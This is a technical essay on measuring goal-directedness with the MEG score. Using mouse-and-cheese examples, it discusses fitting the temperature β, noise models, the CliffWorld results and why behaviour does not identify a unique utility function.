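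Bierlaire's *Testing* describes a correction for the same problem in models of choice: subtract 1 from the total log-likelihood for each fitted parameter. With ten trials and one parameter, this lowers the score by 0.1 nats per trial, which more than cancels the average bias. The observer could also fit β on some recordings and compute the accuracy on others, but this can fail badly when the recordings are short. If the 80% mouse happens to find the cheese in all of the first ten trials, the fitted β is infinite, and its first mistake afterwards receives an infinite penalty.

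The rule that only average utility counts is also less reliable for short recordings. Gleave and Toyer derive it by assuming that chance events occur in the data as often as expected. If the wind should blow a robot off course in one of five recorded runs but does so in three, the formula gives a somewhat wrong accuracy. Averaging the log-probabilities of the robot's recorded actions avoids this particular error, because those probabilities already take the robot's actual position into account.

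### Three proved properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same when the observer adds a constant to the utility function or multiplies it by any number except zero. A measure without this property would be hard to use, because a system's goal doesn't change when someone expresses profit in cents instead of dollars. If a policy has the highest entropy among those that earn 5 dollars on average, it also has the highest entropy among those that earn 500 cents, so the two utility functions give the same candidate policies and the same best predictor. Only the fitted β changes, and it is a hundred times smaller in cents.

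The property depends on fitting β. If the observer fixed β at 1 instead, the accuracy for the mouse that always finds the cheese would be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so a change of units would make the mouse appear more goal-directed. For the 80% mouse, the same change would lower the accuracy from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a uniform guess, because the model with utilities of ±2 gives a mistake a probability of less than 2% and the mouse errs 20% of the time.

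The second result is that the score always lies between zero and the sum of log(n) over the system's decisions. It can't be negative because uniformly random behaviour is always one of the candidate policies, so the best predictor does at least as well as a uniform guess. The upper limit holds because no prediction has an accuracy above zero. A policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal policy for the utility function, or the only worst one. A uniformly random policy scores zero, but so do some others, including that of the mouse that always takes the half piece.

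The third result is that a system scores zero for any utility function that its decisions can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes tomorrow's weather, every policy has the same expected utility for sunshine. The only candidate prediction is then the highest-entropy policy at that level, which is the uniformly random one. The score is the candidate's accuracy minus the accuracy of the uniform guess, and these are now the same, so the score is zero whatever the mouse does.

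### Long tasks and the upper limit

The score adds up over decisions, so a long task can produce a higher score than a short one. If the 80% mouse chooses ten times, with someone placing the cheese afresh each time, it scores 1.93 nats. That is nearly three times the score of a mouse that never errs but chooses only once.

This makes sense if the score measures evidence, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. One trial with the 80% mouse typically multiplies the odds of the fitted goal hypothesis over random movement by exp(0.19) ≈ 1.2. Ten trials multiply them by about 7, and 24 trials by about 100. The perfect mouse's single correct choice only doubles them. But comparing the scores of a chatbot that makes five decisions and an agent that makes five thousand would mislead an evaluator who wants to know how strongly each system tends to pursue a goal.

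Dividing the score by its upper limit puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes tasks of different lengths, or with different numbers of actions, easier to compare. The 80% mouse then gets 0.19/0.69 = 0.28, whether there is one trial or ten. Choice modellers already use this ratio, which they call the *likelihood ratio index*, and Bierlaire warns that its value has no absolute interpretation. For example, 0.28 doesn't mean that the mouse wants the cheese 28% of the time.

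Dividing by the upper limit also discards the amount of evidence, so a single correct turn and a game of a thousand flawless moves both get a 1. The upper limit also counts every decision, including those irrelevant to the goal. Suppose a warehouse robot has to make one turn correctly to reach its dock, and always does. It also makes 99 choices between flashing a red light and a green one. Its score for reaching the dock is 0.69 nats and the upper limit is 69.3, so the ratio is only 0.01 even though the robot always reaches its dock.

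The evaluator could instead divide by the highest score any policy can attain for that utility function. The robot would then get a 1. This version rewards doing as well as possible, but it doesn't show whether the goal was hard or easy, and it is undefined when no policy can score above zero. It is probably best to report the raw score, the number of decisions and the highest attainable score together.

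### Systems that minimise the utility

A mouse that moves away from the cheese on 80% of trials scores 0.19 nats, the same as one that moves towards it on 80% of trials. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a utility function is an accident. Avoiding cheese is also a goal, and a mouse that reliably avoids it is no more likely to be doing so by accident than one that reliably finds it.

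They also describe a signed version, which multiplies the score by −1 when the system does worse than random. The cheese-avoiding mouse then gets −0.19. Multiplying the utility function by a negative number would no longer leave the score unchanged, as expected if the sign is to carry information.

The better version depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether training has made an agent pursue its assigned task needs the sign, because otherwise an agent that sabotages the task would look like a success. Someone screening for dangerous systems may prefer the unsigned score. If the utility function is human welfare, a capable system that reliably minimises it is at least as important to detect as one that promotes it. The fitted β has the same sign as the signed score, so the evaluator can report β with the unsigned score and lose no information.

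Seeking and avoiding don't always earn the same score. If only one of ten doors has cheese behind it, a mouse that always picks that door scores log 10 = 2.30 nats. A mouse that always avoids it scores only log(10/9) = 0.11 nats, because a mouse choosing at random would avoid the cheese 90% of the time.

### Goals that are easy to achieve

In the ten-door example, a system can also pursue its goal successfully and still get a low score. If five doors have cheese, a mouse that always picks one of them scores log(10/5) = 0.69 nats. With cheese behind nine doors it scores 0.11, and with cheese behind all ten it scores zero. The upper limit is 2.30 nats in every case, but the mouse reaches it only when a single door has cheese. Critics can fairly ask why the mouse should score lower when more doors have cheese, since it gets the cheese every time.

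When more doors have cheese behind them, a mouse's success in finding cheese is weaker evidence that it is after cheese. If half the doors have cheese, a mouse with no interest in it would find some half the time. When every door has cheese, every policy is optimal, and it would be absurd to give them all the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern in their grid world, where an optimal policy's score halved when they enlarged the goal from one square to four.

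I think this answer works if we read the score as evidence of a goal, but not if we read it as the strength of a desire. A thirsty person in a room full of taps may want water as badly as one in a desert, but will score much lower.

Near-ties can inflate the score. Suppose a mouse can choose 100 grams of cheese, 99 grams or nothing, and always takes the 100 grams. Its policy is the only optimal one, so it scores log 3 = 1.10 nats. If the observer's scale is too coarse to distinguish the two pieces, she treats them as a tie and the score drops to log(3/2) = 0.41 nats. The one-gram difference therefore accounts for more than half of the original score. The mouse deserves that credit if it can detect the difference, but it may just always turn left. The observer can find out by swapping the two pieces at random between trials. A mouse that follows the heavier piece will still score 1.10 nats,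 while one that always turns left will score about 0.41.

### Goals out of reach

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that behavioural definitions like this one are too permissive. In its first example, the mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is therefore equally optimal, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. The paper concludes that, without further qualification, any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

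MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, as the third property requires. Zero means that the goal hypothesis predicts the behaviour no better than a uniform guess, so a mouse that ignores available cheese and moves at random also gets zero. Rajcic and Søgaard know that MEG gives their mouse this score, but argue that it doesn't show the mouse lacks the goal, because no behaviour could score higher in that grid. They are right that zero is the highest attainable score there, but it is also the lowest. Their conclusion would follow if MEG measured how close a policy comes to the best attainable score, but it doesn't.

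The objection does have some force against the informal definition that MacDermott and colleagues give before the formula. Under that definition, a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising a utility function. In a grid without cheese, that assumption predicts random movement, so a mouse that moves randomly fits it perfectly and would count as goal-directed. The subtraction in the third step prevents this.

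In the second example, a stone replaces the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the zero result may already cover this case, and it does if the observer describes the stone correctly. A stone has only one available action, so the upper limit on its score is log 1 = 0. If she wrongly listed three actions (moving towards the cheese, moving away and staying put), the stone would score log(3/2) = 0.41 nats. It would appear to be avoiding the cheese, because it always stays put and never gets the cheese, which is the worst possible result.

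The third example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the zero result applies depends on how one formalises the case and what it means to affect the utility. MacDermott and colleagues state the result for a graph with no causal path from the decisions to the utility, and an observer could reasonably draw such a path here, since the mouse's moves change where it is before it is swallowed. But their proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility. If the utility depends only on the mouse being swallowed, this condition holds and the score is zero however the observer draws the graph. If the utility also depends on how long the mouse survives, its moves matter and the score can be positive, but the observer is then testing a different goal.

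Rajcic and Søgaard object more broadly that MEG fails to distinguish between having a goal and being able to reach it. A prisoner who wants to escape from a cell with no way out scores zero for escaping, because nothing the prisoner does changes the chance of getting out. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean it is absent. To detect the prisoner's goal, an observer would have to unlock the door or choose a utility function whose value the prisoner can still affect, such as the number of times someone tries the handle.

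## How the temperature affects the score

In the scores calculated so far, the observer chose β after seeing the behaviour. She could instead fix it in advance, so that she tunes nothing to the system she is judging. The temperature 1/β then becomes part of the hypothesis, and a bad choice can hide a goal that the mouse plainly has. (This is not the sampling temperature that users set on a language model, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word.)

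### Fixing β in advance

When the utilities are +1 and −1, a mouse with an average utility of u beats a uniform guess by

gain = β · u − log cosh β

where cosh β is the average of exp(β) and exp(−β). The average utility is 0.2 for a mouse that goes towards the cheese on 60% of trials, 0.6 for the 80% mouse and 1 for a mouse that never errs. Their gains in nats are:

| β | Success rate the model predicts | 60% mouse | 80% mouse | Perfect mouse |
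|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.015 | 0.055 | 0.095 |
| log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 80% | −0.085 | 0.193 | 0.470 |
| 1 | 88% | −0.234 | 0.166 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 98% | −0.925 | −0.125 | 0.675 |
| Fitted to each mouse | same as the mouse's | 0.020 | 0.193 | 0.693 |

At β = 0.1 the model predicts nearly random movement, so even the perfect mouse gets a low score. At β = 2 the 80% mouse makes far more mistakes than the model predicts, and an observer who assumed that value would conclude the mouse has no interest in cheese.

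Guessing β too high lowers the gain more than guessing it too low. For the 80% mouse, halving the best β lowers the gain from 0.193 to 0.149, while doubling it lowers the gain to 0.078. Any β between zero and the best value gives some gain, but if β is too high, the gain can fall below zero without limit. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found the same asymmetry in simulations of inverse reinforcement learning, where overestimating β made the inferred utility function worse and underestimating it did much less harm. When a person makes a mistake, the probability that the model assigns to that choice under the true utility function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

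### Why β can't be the score itself

β describes how sharply a system favours better actions, but an evaluator can't report it in place of the full calculation, because behaviour can't separate β from the scale of the utilities. The two enter the Boltzmann formula only as a product, so utilities of ±10 with a β of 0.069 predict the same behaviour as utilities of ±1 with a β of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the same holds for soft-optimal policies in long tasks, because the entropy bonus changes in proportion to the utilities.

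Psychologists face this problem when they compare people. Suppose two participants play for points, and one picks the better option more reliably. She may be less noisy, or she may care more about points. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020) show in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* that an experimenter who assumes everyone values points equally will attribute the whole difference to β. They compare β to a car's fuel efficiency, which is measured in litres per kilometre because neither litres nor kilometres alone would describe it. The experimenter has likewise measured β per unit of reward.

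One can always set the scale by convention. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026), a study of how to estimate utilities from pairwise choices, holds the noise scale fixed and estimates only the utilities. Another convention is to rescale every utility function to run from 0 to 1, but β then has meaning only relative to that rescaling. For the 80% mouse, the rescaled β is 1.39. If the observer adds a cat with a utility of −19 to the far end of the grid, the range of utilities grows from 2 to 20 and the rescaled β becomes 13.9, even though the mouse never goes near the cat and behaves exactly as before.

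Within one task and for one utility function, a higher β means a higher average utility, so β ranks systems that do better than random in the same order as the MEG score. But a β of 2 per game won does not make a chess program more agentic than a trading program with a β of 0.01 per dollar.

Fitting β removes this problem, because trying every β also means trying every value of the product, so the MEG score doesn't depend on the units of utility. MacDermott and colleagues point out that researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often put a neural network's utilities directly into the formula. This amounts to fixing β at 1 and would make the score depend on the units again.

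Fixing β does less damage when the aim is to infer the goal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner who assumes the wrong β, but is otherwise right about the noise, still ranks all policies correctly given enough data. The inferred utilities rescale to compensate for the error, so a learner who assumes twice the true β infers utilities half as large. When the observer specifies the utility function in advance, as in known-utility MEG, the utilities can't adjust, and the full error in β affects the score.

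### One β for every situation

Fitting gives the observer only a single β for the whole task, and that becomes a restriction when the stakes vary. Suppose that on half the trials the cheese is small, with utilities of ±1, and on the other half it is large, with utilities of ±10. The mouse knows which it is and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time in both cases. The small cheese alone would need a β of 0.69 and the large cheese alone would need 0.069. The best compromise is about 0.078:

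| | Actual success | Predicted success | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cheese (±1) | 80% | 54% | 0.044 |
| Large cheese (±10) | 80% | 83% | 0.190 |
| Average | 80% | 68% | 0.117 |

The same behaviour scores 0.193 when the stakes are equal. The compromise temperature is close to the one for the large cheese because the fitted model only has to match average utility, and mistakes about the large cheese affect that ten times as much. If the large cheese were worth a hundred times as much as the small one, the score would fall to 0.098, because the observer would get almost no credit for predicting what the mouse does about small cheese.

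This penalty is partly justified, because we would expect a mouse that valued the large cheese ten times as much to take more care over it, and this mouse doesn't. A mouse that went towards the small cheese 54% of the time and the large one 83% of the time would earn the same average utility of 3.3 while behaving more randomly. But some mistakes don't depend on the stakes. If the mouse's paws slip on one trial in five, whatever the size of the cheese, then 0.117 understates how well the goal explains its behaviour.

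It is worse to use a β fitted at one set of stakes to predict choices at another. If the observer kept the β of 0.69 that she fitted to the small cheese, she would expect about one mistake in a million with the large cheese, and her gain there would be −2.08 nats. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) reports a related problem in economics, where models of noisy choice between lotteries make counterintuitive predictions when researchers extrapolate from small stakes.

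Human choices vary less with the stakes than a single β implies. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people learned to choose between two symbols in each of several pairs. One symbol in each pair gave the better result 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. The stake was €1 for some pairs and 10 cents for others. A Boltzmann chooser that had learned the values in euros and chose the better symbol 80% of the time for €1 would choose it only 53% of the time for 10 cents. The participants' success rates at the two stakes differed by only 10 percentage points in one experiment and 5 in the other.

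Either the participants had a higher β for small stakes, or they valued 10 cents more highly when nothing larger was on offer. Their choices within the original pairs fit both explanations, because those choices depend only on the product of β and utility. Bavard and colleagues distinguished between the explanations with a second test that mixed symbols from different pairs. Participants preferred the better 10-cent symbol, worth 7.5 cents on average, to the worse €1 symbol, worth 25 cents. A model in which only the noise adapts to the stakes can't produce this reversal, and it fitted the data worse than a model that mixes absolute values with values rescaled to the situation. If a single β fits badly, an observer should therefore suspect the utility function as well as the noise model.

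### The CliffWorld experiment

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a grid world with 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and its goal is the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would, towards the cliff. The agent gets a reward of +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

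MacDermott and colleagues computed known-utility MEG for each of their ε-greedy policies, using the environment's own reward as the utility function. They also computed unknown-utility MEG, which is the highest score they could find for any utility function in a class. The class they used was the functions of the agent's position that a small neural network can express.

| ε | Known-utility MEG (nats) | Unknown-utility MEG (nats) |
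|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Known-utility MEG rises slightly at ε = 0.9, perhaps because this policy does a little worse than random, which the unsigned score also counts. The result at the top of the table is more surprising. At ε = 0.1, the policy departs from the optimal one only occasionally, but it scores 2.4. That is 6% of the 37.8 that the optimal policy scored for the same single goal square in the paper's other experiment, on goals of different sizes.

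At the best-fitting β, the modelled agent earns the same average reward as the real one, and the score is how much less random the modelled policy is than a uniform one. So a policy only 2.4 nats away from uniformly random, over the whole task, could earn as much as the policy with ε = 0.1, by acting randomly where mistakes lose little reward and much less randomly near the cliff. The ε-greedy agent rarely acts at random, but it does so as often near the cliff as anywhere else.

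Assuming the wrong kind of noise can lower the score substantially. Suppose an agent beside a cliff can move towards the goal (utility 1), wait (0) or step off the edge (−10). An ε-greedy agent with a mistake probability of ε = 0.1 takes these actions 90%, 5% and 5% of the time, for an average utility of 0.4. The Boltzmann policy with the same average has a β of 0.32 and takes them 57%, 41% and 2% of the time. It greatly overestimates how often the agent waits, because a β high enough to make waiting rare would make falls almost impossible. The score is 0.34 nats. An observer who used the correct ε-greedy noise would beat a uniform guess by 0.70 nats, and an agent that never erred would score 1.10. About half of the drop from 1.10 to 0.34 comes from the agent's real unpredictability, and the rest from the wrong noise model.

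MacDermott and colleagues don't separate the drop in CliffWorld caused by the noise itself from the drop caused by the mismatch between ε-greedy and Boltzmann mistakes, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume that the agent has four moves at each step, one of them best, and that it spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three. If the observer knew the noise exactly, the agent would get 69% of the optimal policy's score at ε = 0.1, or about 26 nats out of 37.8. The mismatch would account for the remaining drop, from 26 to 2.4, which is about two-thirds of the total. The figure of 2.4 is therefore poor evidence that the agent has nearly lost its goal.

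The unknown-utility score of 26.1 is close to that estimate, probably because the neural network can find a utility function under which the agent's various mistakes all lose about the same amount of utility. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is a Boltzmann policy for some set of action values, and that some reward function produces those values. The CliffWorld network is more constrained because its utilities depend only on the agent's position, but it may still be able to imitate much of the ε-greedy noise. If so, part of what it has learned is the agent's pattern of mistakes rather than its goals, and the gap between the two columns reflects a difference in noise models as well as goals.

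ε-greedy noise can be less of a problem for inferring the goal. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner who assumes Boltzmann choices still infers which policies are optimal, as long as the best action in each state is the most probable one. Their result uses action values calculated as if every later action were optimal. It doesn't extend to soft-optimal policies, which may favour an inferior action because it leads to more options, as the mouse did when it chose the tunnel with three bowls.

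### Letting the noise vary

Letting β differ between situations would correct for unequal stakes. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s) of the state, to describe people who are skilled in some situations and clumsy in others. The mouse with two sizes of cheese would then get a β of 0.69 for one size and 0.069 for the other, and its score would return to 0.193. Lerner's experiments are preliminary. The method recovered the parameters of simulated agents in a small grid world, but there are no results for people.

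If β(s) can vary too freely, the measure can give a high score to a system that isn't pursuing the goal. For example, a mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, finds it only half the time, so with a single β it scores zero for wanting cheese. If β can take any value in each situation, the observer can set it to plus infinity when the cheese is on the left and minus infinity when it is on the right. This makes every prediction correct and gives the mouse the maximum score of 0.69 nats. Even if negative values are forbidden, the mouse still gets half of that. A single β prevents this because the same goal, pursued with the same competence, has to explain what the mouse does in both situations.

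Lerner notes a similar redundancy when the utility function is also unknown. One person's behaviour is not enough to determine which of the model's parameters describe the goal and which describe the mistakes. Data from several people who share a goal can help, since whatever they have in common is more likely to be the goal.

A safer approach is to tie β to something the observer can measure separately. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) do this for the human judgements that developers use to train language models. A second language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced each judgement, and β for that judgement falls as the estimate rises. They trained models on data in which biased answers outnumbered correct ones three to one, and the adjustment made the models prefer the unbiased answer more often.

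That method would be circular if an observer used it for MEG, because the estimate depends on which answer the person chose. If she set β to zero whenever the 80% mouse went the wrong way and to infinity whenever it went the right way, the mouse's score would rise from 0.19 to 0.55 nats, but she would be choosing β after seeing the move she was supposed to predict. A β used in the score can depend only on what she knows before the move. Horter and colleagues describe earlier work that meets this condition by basing β on the annotator's expertise or on a model's prediction of how difficult the question will be.

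Another repair is to keep one β and add a lapse rate ε, the share of choices that the system makes at random whatever the stakes. With n actions, the probability of an action becomes

π(a | s) = ε/n + (1 − ε) · (Boltzmann probability of a)

*Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task* uses this formula for a task with four actions. For the mouse with two sizes of cheese, a lapse rate of 0.4 and an infinite β predict 80% success at both stakes, which restores the score of 0.193. The mouse that always turns left still scores zero, because ε and β are the same on both sides. A lapse rate is therefore a better fix than an unrestricted β(s), and it would also suit the ε-greedy agents in CliffWorld. However, with a lapse rate, the maximum entropy argument no longer justifies the predictions, and average utility alone no longer determines the score. The observer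 also has one more number to fit, so short recordings will inflate the score further.

A lapse, or apparently careless choice, may still serve the animal's goal. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* considers two explanations for lapses. The animal may make a mistake, or it may deliberately try other options to learn how rewarding they are. If it is exploring, it should explore more when the rewards are uncertain, so β should be low at first and rise as the animal learns. An observer who fits one β to the whole period would count that exploration as noise.

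Economists call a version of ε-greedy choice a *tremble model*. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) proposes an index of rationality for such choosers. The index falls as mistakes become more common, but beyond a certain point it rises again, because a perfectly rational chooser who is indifferent between all the options would also choose completely at random. MEG avoids this reversal by subtracting the accuracy of a uniform guess, so behaviour that indifference would explain scores zero.

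Before adding parameters, the observer should check that her data come from a single system. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. Under a Boltzmann model with one β, the odds multiply, so people should choose KitKat over fruit snacks about 88% of the time, but they did so 61% of the time. Si shows that a mixture of people with different fixed tastes, none of whom ever chooses at random, would produce the same percentages. The gap is therefore not enough to show that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare and that the pair needs a lower β. Records pooled from many copies of an AI agent, each with different instructions, could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

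## Why behaviour does not reveal a unique utility function

Unknown-utility MEG is the highest score that any utility function in a class achieves. Several functions can achieve that same score, so behaviour can determine the score without identifying one of them as the system's goal.

This happens even with the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the observer considers only whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three possible utility functions: the mouse wants cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care. Not caring scores zero. Wanting cheese scores 0.193 nats, and wanting to avoid it scores the same with a negative β, so two opposite goals share the highest score.

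The observer can break this tie by ruling out negative values of β. In tasks with more than one step, other ties remain.

### Every policy is soft-optimal for some utility function

Suppose a mouse at a junction turns left 80% of the time. The left tunnel leads to a nest and the right tunnel to an empty box, and the trial ends when the mouse reaches either one. If β is 1, odds of 4 to 1 mean that going left is worth log 4 ≈ 1.39 more to the mouse than going right. The mouse may value the nest at 1.39 and not care which way it turns, or value turning left at 1.39 and not care about the nest. It may also value the turn at 10 and the nest at −8.61. All of these utility functions predict the same behaviour, because only the sum of the two values affects the odds.

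Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved how general this is. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function V that assigns a number to each state. Then π is exactly soft-optimal for the rewards

r(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, a number that shrinks the value of each later step. MEG's tasks end after a fixed number of steps and don't discount, so γ is 1 and V is zero once the task is over. (In such tasks, V and r may also depend on the time.)

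The proof takes three lines. First add the discounted value of the next state to the reward, as in the soft Bellman equation. The last term cancels:

Q(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + V(s)

Then take the soft maximum over actions:

(1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(s, a)) = V(s) + (1/β) · log Σ π(a | s) = V(s)

The sum of the probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so V really is the soft value of each state. Finally, the Boltzmann formula gives each action the probability

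exp(β · [Q(s, a) − V(s)]) = π(a | s)

which is the policy we started with. If the task never ends, one more step is necessary, to show that no other V solves the soft Bellman equation. Cao and colleagues prove this for γ below 1.

The behaviour is consistent with any V. At the junction, setting V to zero in the nest gives the mouse that enjoys turning left, and setting it to 1.39 gives the mouse that wants the nest. Once the observer has picked a V, the formula determines the reward function. A grid with 40 squares and four moves has 160 unknown rewards. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per square, or 120 numbers, because the fourth follows from the other three. That leaves 40 numbers undetermined, one value of V for each square.

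*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar, who established it in econometrics in 2002. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit that the observer also learns nothing about the rewards in situations the system never reaches. Researchers who need a single answer therefore pick one by convention. For example, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the least-squares representative of the functions that fit. This makes the answer unique, but it gives no reason to think that the mouse has that goal rather than another.

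This ambiguity matters only when the observer asks what the mouse values for its own sake, or what it would do if someone moved the nest. All the utility functions that fit the junction mouse's behaviour give the left path a value 1.39 higher than the right one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show more generally that if the observer is right about the noise and the environment, every utility function that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in that environment in the same order.

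### If utilities may depend on actions

The formula of Cao and colleagues has an awkward consequence for unknown-utility MEG. Suppose the observer admits every utility function, including those that reward particular actions in particular situations. One of them makes the soft-optimal policy identical to the observed one, and no prediction can do better than the policy itself. Its accuracy is minus the policy's entropy. Subtracting the accuracy of a uniform guess gives

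score = maximum possible entropy − entropy of the policy

The utility function has dropped out. The score now measures only how predictable the system is.

Consider a mouse that goes left 80% of the time wherever the cheese is. Like the mouse in the previous section that always turned left, it scores zero for wanting cheese, but it scores 0.193 nats for wanting to go left. The table compares it with some other mice:

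| | Score for cheese | Score for going left | Score with any utility function allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Goes left 80% of the time | 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column can't distinguish a mouse that tracks cheese from one whose bent leg always pulls it to the left. A typewriter with a stuck key would score higher than any of them. It prints the same one of 26 letters every time, so it scores log 26 ≈ 3.26 nats per letter under a utility function that rewards printing that letter.

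(The theorem requires every action to have a positive probability, which is not true of the stuck key. But a utility of 1 for the letter it prints and 0 for the others, with β at infinity, predicts it perfectly.)

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful, since the text consists of the model's own actions. They avoid the trivial result by not letting utility depend on the system's actions. An observer who restricts the class of utility functions in this way has to justify the restriction.

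*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that some goal can explain every system with inputs and outputs, so whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on a prior choice of what counts as having one. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can pass for one whose goal is 20°. The paper also cites a classical result from inverse reinforcement learning, that a utility function which is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. This holds if the observer requires only that the system never choose an inferior action, because all actions then tie for best. MEG removes this ambiguity, though not the others, because its Boltzmann model predicts that an indifferent system chooses uniformly at random. The zero utility function therefore scores zero and explains only random behaviour.

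### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

So far the observer has known how the mouse turns its goal into moves and has been unsure only about the goal. Usually she knows neither. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this harder case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*, which includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

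Take a mouse that always goes to the cheese. At least four splits fit:

- It wants cheese and plans perfectly.
- It hates cheese and always picks the worst option available.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves whatever the reward function is.
- It wants to make exactly these moves, and makes them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, the mouse might want sunshine but have a planner that ignores the weather and makes it walk to the cheese.

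Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest split, as scientists usually do with competing explanations, makes matters worse. They measure a split's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. A program that specifies a planner and a reward function needs only a few more instructions to apply one to the other and output the policy, so no split's program can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The last two splits in the list are degenerate, yet they are about as simple as a split can be, because describing them takes only a few more instructions than describing the policy. For the mouse that wants to make exactly these moves, the extra instructions are "reward 1 for the move that the policy makes and 0 for any other".

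A realistic account of a person is longer, because it has to describe their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account would have to state how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Preferring simpler accounts doesn't rule out the reversed split either, because turning "wants cheese, plans well" into "hates cheese, plans as badly as possible" takes only two minus signs.

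Armstrong and Mindermann concede two limits to their argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Their claim that realistic accounts are long is also an informal conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "realistic". In any ordinary language, neither limit affects the reversed split, which is enough to show that we can't distinguish a goal from its opposite using a preference for short explanations. Because people do read each other's goals with some success, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what reasonable behaviour looks like.

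MEG avoids much of this ambiguity by assuming a Boltzmann planner. The hypothesis that the mouse wants sunshine scores zero, since the mouse can't affect the weather. A planner that ignores its reward function isn't a Boltzmann planner except at β = 0. The hypothesis that the mouse wants to make exactly these moves remains possible only if the class of utility functions includes ones that depend on actions. The reversed split also remains possible, because MEG allows negative values of β. This is the tie between loving and hating cheese from the start of this section.

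The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, except that worse mistakes are less likely, while real mistakes often follow other patterns. Suppose a mouse wants cheese but has a stiff leg. When the cheese is on the right, the mouse always gets there. When the cheese is on the left, the leg makes it turn right on 70% of trials. If the cheese is on each side half the time, the mouse finds it 65% of the time and goes right 85% of the time. Its score is 0.05 nats for wanting cheese and 0.27 for wanting to go right. The wrong goal scores higher because the model doesn't account for the stiff leg and so treats a regular error as a preference.

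The mouse's moves alone can't show whether it has a stiff leg or prefers the right-hand side, though an X-ray might. If the observer described the leg as part of the environment, so that attempts to turn left often fail, the cheese hypothesis would fit the moves much better. The figure of 0.27 is still correct as a statement about prediction, because an observer who doesn't know about the stiff leg predicts this mouse better by assuming that it likes the right.

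### Which wrong assumptions are safe

Since no noise model is exactly right, it matters which errors still let a learner rank all policies correctly. Assuming the wrong β is one such error, as the previous section explained. Skalse and Abate prove that, for soft-optimal policies, it is the only one. Any other error in the noise model can lead the learner to rank policies wrongly. If the learner instead assumes perfectly optimal choices, any error in that assumption can make the ranking wrong.

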